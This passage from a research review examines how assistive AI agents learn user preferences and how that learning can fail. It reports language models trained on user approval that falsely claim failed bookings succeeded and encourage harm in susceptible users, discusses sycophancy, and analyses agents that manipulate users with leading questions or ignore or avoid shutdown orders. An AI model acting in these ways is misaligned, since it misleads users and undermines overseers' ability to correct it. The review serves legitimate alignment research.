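The simulator also predicted the agent's results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second. Seshadri and colleagues then examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user, compared with 40.0% of those with the simulator. People misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them.

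These findings make some earlier results look too optimistic. Cooperative simulated users give an advantage to any method that depends on good answers, so the gains from asking in *LHAW* and DiscoBench would probably be smaller with real people. Real users may also be unable to answer a technical question about software, or may not yet have a preference. Comparisons between methods are safer if both face the same simulator, unless one relies more on cooperation than the other. This objection applies less to REVOIR, which held up when its simulated users dismissed many of its questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking stays the same.

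### A person who is still learning what they like

Even a perfectly honest user can mislead an agent if they are still finding out what they like. The model from Chan and colleagues mentioned earlier, the assistive multi-armed bandit, builds on a standard problem named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round:

1. the person suggests an option, based on their experience so far;
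2. the robot chooses an option, which may be a different one;
3. the person sees the robot's choice and experiences the reward.

The robot never sees the reward, so it has to learn from the person's suggestions. If the person already knows what they like and makes only random mistakes, the robot can choose whatever they have suggested most often. If it does this, it will make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the two work together.

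The same rule can fail permanently with someone who is still learning what they prefer. Suppose a traveller's first early flight is badly delayed, so they ask for late flights from then on. Because the requests are consistent, the agent keeps booking late flights, and the traveller never finds out that early flights are usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that the person and the agent can get stuck on a worse option this way. They also prove that the agent can avoid this by trying every option from time to time, at longer and longer intervals, provided the person most often suggests whatever has done best so far.

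Simulations with four options and 50 rounds measured how much a robot's help changed the total reward. Each successful choice was worth 1.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows | Robot assumes they usually pick the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
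| In proportion to the chance that each option is best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours options that could turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Explores almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Four of the five learners did worse with help from a robot that ignored their learning than with no help. The exception, who favours options that could turn out well, is the only one based on a model of how people behave in such tasks, so it isn't clear that real people would be worse off. Assuming a simple, fallible learner may be a safeguard. In the last column, a robot that did this helped everyone except the person who hardly needed help, even when that assumption was wrong.

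Lawrence Chan, the paper's lead author, reassessed it in 2026. He still thinks it is important to recognise that people learn their preferences through experience, but he worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting and would have liked a test with real human data. He also thinks modelling human learning explicitly is hard, and that nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper. In his view, researchers largely abandoned the wider work on assistance games because it was too hard to apply to large models and they learned little from it. RLHF became standard instead. It doesn't include a person acting alongside the AI or explicitly model that person's uncertainty about what they like. "Abandoned" is a little strong, given *AssistanceZero* and the two 2026 papers on assistance games described earlier, but all three assume that the person knows what they want.

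### Preferences and mistakes

Observing someone for longer doesn't necessarily reveal whether they prefer an option or keep choosing it by mistake. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah agrees that someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite goal. The exponential formula from the first section has the same problem because it depends only on β × worth, so changing the sign of both leaves the probability of each choice unchanged.

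We also can't tell from behaviour whether a user is careless with a strong preference or careful with a mild one. Suppose a user picks the better flight four times in five. This fits a β of 0.17 and a difference of 8 points between the flights, or a β of 0.34 and a difference of 4. With the usual 70% prior, a true answer is worth 2.4 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

Shah and three colleagues tried to learn people's goals and mistakes together, using neural networks and simulated behaviour. Without further assumptions, the goals they learned were so arbitrary that pursuing them earned about zero reward on average. They then tried two ways of adding information, both of which assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One learns the person's mistakes from tasks where the goal is known, then uses them to interpret the person's behaviour in other tasks. The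 other assumes people are nearly optimal, so it starts from a perfect planner and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. Shah calls the first method unrealistic in practice. Filan suggests that experimenters can sometimes come close to knowing the goal by paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one.

Most agents described so far assume that people make mistakes at random. Shah considers this a reasonable default but warns that such an agent will treat a systematic mistake as a preference. Suppose a website shows prices in large type and departure times in small type, so a user who wants to leave early still picks the cheap late flight four times in five. After five trips, four of them on the late flight, an agent that assumes random mistakes with a β of 0.17 will be 96% sure that the user wants the cheap flight, up from 30%. More observations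 would make it more confident. A question about departure times could reveal the mistake, because the website's small type wouldn't affect the answer.

### Inferring a bias while giving advice

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski narrow the problem by assuming that the person's biases take a known form. To infer the person's goal and biases from how they respond to its advice, their assistant assumes that the person first picks an action, then switches to the suggestion with probability

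exp(β × gain) ÷ (1 + exp(β × gain))

where the gain is how much better the suggestion looks to the person, who may be biased.

In one test, an assistant helped simulated people choose sights for a day trip from a list of 100. About half of them refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that didn't know this could conclude that someone who refused a distant museum disliked museums. After 11 interactions, inferring whether each person had this bias worked significantly better than assuming that everyone or nobody had it. This success depends on having the right short list of biases, because observing behaviour isn't always enough to tell biases from goals, a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the paper cites.

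De Peuter and Kaski also compared several of the views directly on the day-trip task, testing advice against three alternatives. One assistant asked the person to compare trips and then planned alone, and another watched the person and then took over. The third did the work itself but handed control back at times, an approach they treat as representative of assistance games. Advice beat all three from 18 interactions onwards. An assistant that could also make changes itself beat them from 8, although the person then had less control.

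In a second test, the person managed the stock of three products and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. Giving advice earned 185.5, compared with 165.6 for watching and then taking over and 123.7 for giving no help. Automation given the true goal earned 187.6. When the person could spare little time, however, automating everything from the start using only the prior worked best.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the person's ability to ignore bad suggestions. But the people in their study were simulated, and rejected bad advice because they were programmed with a formula that produces this behavior. With a β of 0.17, a simulated person who has picked the right flight would switch to the wrong one only 20% of the time. The people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted faulty recommendations far more often. De Peuter and Kaski didn't test what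 happens when the assistant's model of the person is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a human.

### Where a wrong model does the most harm

A wrong model of the person does the most harm to an agent that plans its learning and its work as one problem. The agent uses the model to interpret what the person does, predict how they will react and decide when to stop consulting them, so one error can affect all three. In the earlier building-blocks example, a robot that wrongly expected the person to teach it did worse than a simpler one. A wrong model also caused the losses in the bandit simulations. This approach is still attractive because the agent can plan for the person's learning and biases, and it does very well when its model is about right.

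The other approaches fail in more limited ways. An agent that weighs each question may misjudge an answer's value, and so ask an unnecessary question or skip a useful one. If the agent settles preferences first, a false answer can affect the whole job, but the user can check a written specification before work begins. An agent that acts first can assume less about the user, but it relies on them to notice and explain mistakes. Working out the goal in dialogue has a similar weakness, because users may accept a proposal they don't want.

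Researchers have tested several safeguards, though mostly on simulated people. The Captain in Battleship allows for wrong answers. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant infers the person's biases and leaves the decision to them. *AssistanceZero* based its model of the human partly on recordings of people, then tested the assistant with real players. An agent could also confirm surprising answers, as in the flight example, or compare what people say with what they do. That comparison is most useful when people's words and actions mislead for different reasons.

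## Whether the learner gains by steering or ignoring the user

Users can give wrong answers because of their own mistakes and biases, but an agent can also cause wrong answers through what it asks and how it words the question. If the agent's score depends on what the user says, the agent may gain more from changing the answer than from serving the user well.

Suppose the agent can find a cheap flight worth 10 to a user who wants to save money. The early flight has an awkward connection, so it is worth only 8 to a user who wants to leave early. As before, 30% of users want the cheap flight, and the wrong flight is worth 2. The agent treats whatever the user says as its goal. If it asks an honest question, its expected score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6. If it asks, "You wouldn't pay extra just to leave early, would you?", 60% of users say "cheap", and its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 ×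 8 = 9.2. An agent that maximises this score will ask the leading question.

Users do worse. Half of those who now say "cheap" wanted to leave early, so users get an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.8. The agent's score has risen by 0.6, but the real value of its bookings has fallen by 1.8.

### Choosing which parent to ask

Stuart Armstrong has long argued that an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it may steer the learning towards goals that are easy to achieve. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues work out when this happens. In their main example, a child asks a parent which career to follow and adopts the answer as its goal. Succeeding as a banker gives a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it learns nothing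 by asking and can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask.

The child will ask the mother even if doing so subtracts 1 from the reward, whichever career the child ends up with. Asking her is then the worse choice for both a future banker and a future doctor, but the child still asks because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

The condition that rules this out is that, whatever the agent does,

average of P(θ after the answer), over the possible answers = P(θ before asking)

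Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the average reward function it leads to doesn't depend on the agent's policy. An honest question about flights meets this condition because the agent's belief that the user wants "cheap" is 30% beforehand and still averages 30% afterwards. A leading question violates it because it raises the average to 60%. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse under every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some reassignment of the rewards would lead the agent to choose such a policy.

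They also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, a pile of money (a reward of 10 for a banker) and a stethoscope (a reward of 1 for a doctor). Each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward. For comparison, they treated the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Reward it expected | Reward by the mother's answer | Reward of an agent that couldn't influence its goal |
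|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, with equal chance | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could already predict. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would force it to take the less valuable stethoscope. Christiano's delivery robot similarly took a detour to avoid its user.

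The third case meets the averaging condition, since each parent is equally likely to say "banker", but the agent still goes to the convenient parent instead of the one whose answer counts. In a more extreme example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game, and the agent normally earns its reward if that side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the reward if that side loses instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win stays at one half, so the condition holds, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose.

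Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the agent's actions can't change, so that asking only reveals them. They show that a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a hypothetical. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise what somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. A booking agent could similarly aim for what the user would have said in reply to a neutral question, though it would have to estimate that answer.

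### What a correct model changes

People who work on assistance games can reply that the flight agent went wrong by treating the answer as its goal. In an assistance game, the user's preferences exist before the agent acts, and an answer is only evidence about them. If the agent knows how its wording affects people, it will conclude that a user who says "cheap" after the leading question is only 50% likely to mean it.

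| | Expected worth to an agent with a correct model |
|---|---|
| Book the early flight without asking | 6.2 |
| Ask the leading question | 6.8 |
| Ask the honest question | 8.6 |

This agent prefers the honest question because it will learn more from the answer, so its designers don't have to add a rule against manipulation. Christiano's fixed goal, described earlier, works for the same reason.

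The reply assumes that the agent's model of how users answer is correct, and that leading questions come only from planning. An agent that believes every answer is true, however it words the question, has no reason to plan a leading question, but it may ask one by accident and trust the answer. Training can also produce leading questions without planning. If developers reward a model whenever users end up satisfied, training reinforces whatever wording led to that, whether or not the model has learned why it worked.

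The other assumption is that the user's preferences exist before the agent starts learning them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking the user. This is hard to do when the agent is meant to learn on the job, and harder if the user's preferences are still forming.

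### Preferences that an agent can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that θ is fixed. In their model, θ can change at every step, partly because of what the agent does. Their simplest example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the agent shows him one anyway, he gives it a reward of −100, but he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives the next one +100. An agent that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. The converted Bob wants the agent to continue, although the original Bob would have wanted it never to show him the first one.

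No calculation can settle whether Bob's evaluation before or after the influence is right. The same numbers could apply to a child who hates the first piano lesson and loves the later ones, and most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count and find a flaw in each.

| Which preferences judge the agent | Main weakness |
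|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The agent can gain by making the person easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | Objections from before the change count for nothing |
| Those the person started with | The person can't change their mind, and the agent may still influence them |
| Those the person would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help the person develop better ones |
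| Those at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at each moment, with the agent looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the agent is less capable |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All possible sets, which must agree that the agent is no worse than no agent | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

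An assistance game with a fixed θ comes closest to the third row. Carroll and colleagues illustrate that row's danger with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An agent that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to become one and keep encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

Planning further ahead can also give the agent new reasons to influence the user and remove others. An agent that looked only two steps ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob, because his second reaction would cancel out his first. But a website that looks one step ahead will show clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, and planning further ahead would correct this. The fourth approach in this report, planning the learning and the work as one problem, can therefore have both effects.

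A more recent proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), limits how much a system can influence a person's preferences. It compares how those preferences would develop with the system and with a baseline system, then limits both the total difference and the largest shift in a single step. This would restrain an agent that tried to change a traveller's tastes in one conversation. But somebody has to choose the baseline, and the limits don't distinguish a manipulated preference from one the traveller formed after a useful explanation.

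An agent can also have a reason to steer the user that has nothing to do with learning. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalised models but warns that they could gradually move people towards preferences that are commercially valuable to others. If a booking service earns more commission on one airline, an agent working for the service gains by describing that airline favourably, even when it knows exactly what the traveller wants. None of Armstrong's conditions prevents this, because the agent already has the wrong goal.

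### Models trained to please users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this kind of incentive affects language models in practice. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been trained for safety, to get more approval from simulated users.

In one task, a user asked the model to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give negative feedback when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to discourage the trip with questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Like the leading question about flights, this last tactic changes the user's request to suit what the agent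 can deliver.

The model could also single out susceptible users. Williams and colleagues set up conversations resembling therapy so that as few as 2% of users were likely to approve of harmful encouragement, and gave the model background information about each user. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users but behaved properly with the rest. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly detected no change, so a company that checked average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

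The remedies tested had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little in the therapy task, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Another remedy used a second model to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying, but the model discouraged users from booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

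These experiments show what such training can reward, but not how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable, and they call one of their four tasks unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the experiments provide little evidence about slow changes in someone's preferences. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

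A milder version reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed along with other changes. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI gave this more weight than the concerns of some expert testers, who had felt that something was slightly off.

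In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when flattery eventually disappoints people. But if Carroll and colleagues are right, it could also reward a model for making its users easier to satisfy.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a related problem, exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values or lead the user to act against those values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later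 regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

Williams and colleagues had to build into their simulation the assumption that some users approve of replies that may harm them. The finding by Sharma and colleagues supports that assumption for real users, but it doesn't show that Claude learned to steer people to get approval. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, and they note that some users may simply want to hand over decisions.

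Tests of current models don't yet give a general rate of manipulation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that rates varied widely with the scenario and the instructions, and that different models manipulated most in different tasks. The highest rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, which instructions in real products rarely do. A booking service would therefore have to test its own agent on its own bookings, including ones that fail.

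### When the agent has heard enough

An agent that treats answers as evidence about a fixed goal has little reason to steer the user, but it can have a reason to stop listening. Answers and corrections become less valuable to the agent as it grows more certain of the goal, and they have no value once it is completely certain.

Suppose an agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket, worth 10 if the user wants it and −20 if not. It can buy the ticket at once or show it to the user, who can cancel. If the agent is 70% sure the user wants the ticket, buying at once is worth 1 and letting a reliable user decide is worth 7. At 99%, the figures are 9.7 and 9.9, so the agent gains little by asking. But if the user makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, letting them decide is worth only 9.4, less than buying at once. In this example, with that error rate, the agent should ignore the user once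 it is more than about 97% sure they want the ticket.

In the off-switch game, a version of this choice, a robot can act or let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the game to show that a robot has a reason to accept being switched off when it is uncertain about the person's preferences. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

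If the agent's 97% is accurate, ignoring the user is the better policy on average. But a wrong model can produce the same confidence. In the last section, for example, the website with small departure times made an agent 96% sure of the wrong flight. A designer could cap the agent's confidence at 95%, so that in this example it always lets the user cancel, but a cap doesn't help if the agent misunderstands what a cancellation means.

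*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an agent could ignore an instruction to stop. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error gives the agent the formula 2 + 52θ instead. This agent calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it always prefers it. If the person tells it to stop because θ is 1, the agent can correctly infer θ but value the risky action at 54, which strengthens its preference for continuing.

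The faulty formula occurs together with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and each of these loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other case can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. Giving the person an off switch does not change this if the agent decides for itself whether to obey it.

If the designer instead programs the agent to obey every order to shut down, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. This earns 1 with a working agent and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty agent may avoid any situation where the person can give the order. Carey tried rewarding the agent for shutting down. A large reward made even a working agent shut itself down. A reward equal to what the agent would otherwise have earned worked only if avoiding the switch left the agent slightly worse off, and failed if avoiding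 it brought a small benefit.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who also work on assistance games, have a partial answer. They prove that an agent with correct beliefs about θ does no harm on average by departing from its orders, and they propose a check for incorrect beliefs. The agent follows orders for a trial period and compares them with its model's predictions. If the predictions were poor, it obeys the person from then on. Carey replies that this check would miss some errors. An agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one, and records both under the same name, would predict its orders perfectly and then carry out the bad action every time.

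In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI, Hadfield-Menell described assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. He said that current methods couldn't track uncertainty about goals well enough for systems powerful enough to be a threat, and he wanted researchers to put a lot of work into estimating that uncertainty. He also thought that assistance games could help in the short term because they lead designers to expect continuing oversight instead of collecting training data only once.

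Carey's objection makes Armstrong's remedy harder to use. The surest way to stop an agent from steering its goal is to define the goal beforehand and put it out of the agent's reach, but the user has to be able to correct any errors in that definition. Letting the agent's own learning process handle the corrections would bring back the incentive to steer. Carey would instead put the power to stop the agent in a small, separate module that programmers can check thoroughly, and give the agent no reason to disable it. For a booking agent, the bank could refuse any payment the user hasn't confirmed, whatever the agent believes about the user. This would work only if the agent had no other way to pay.
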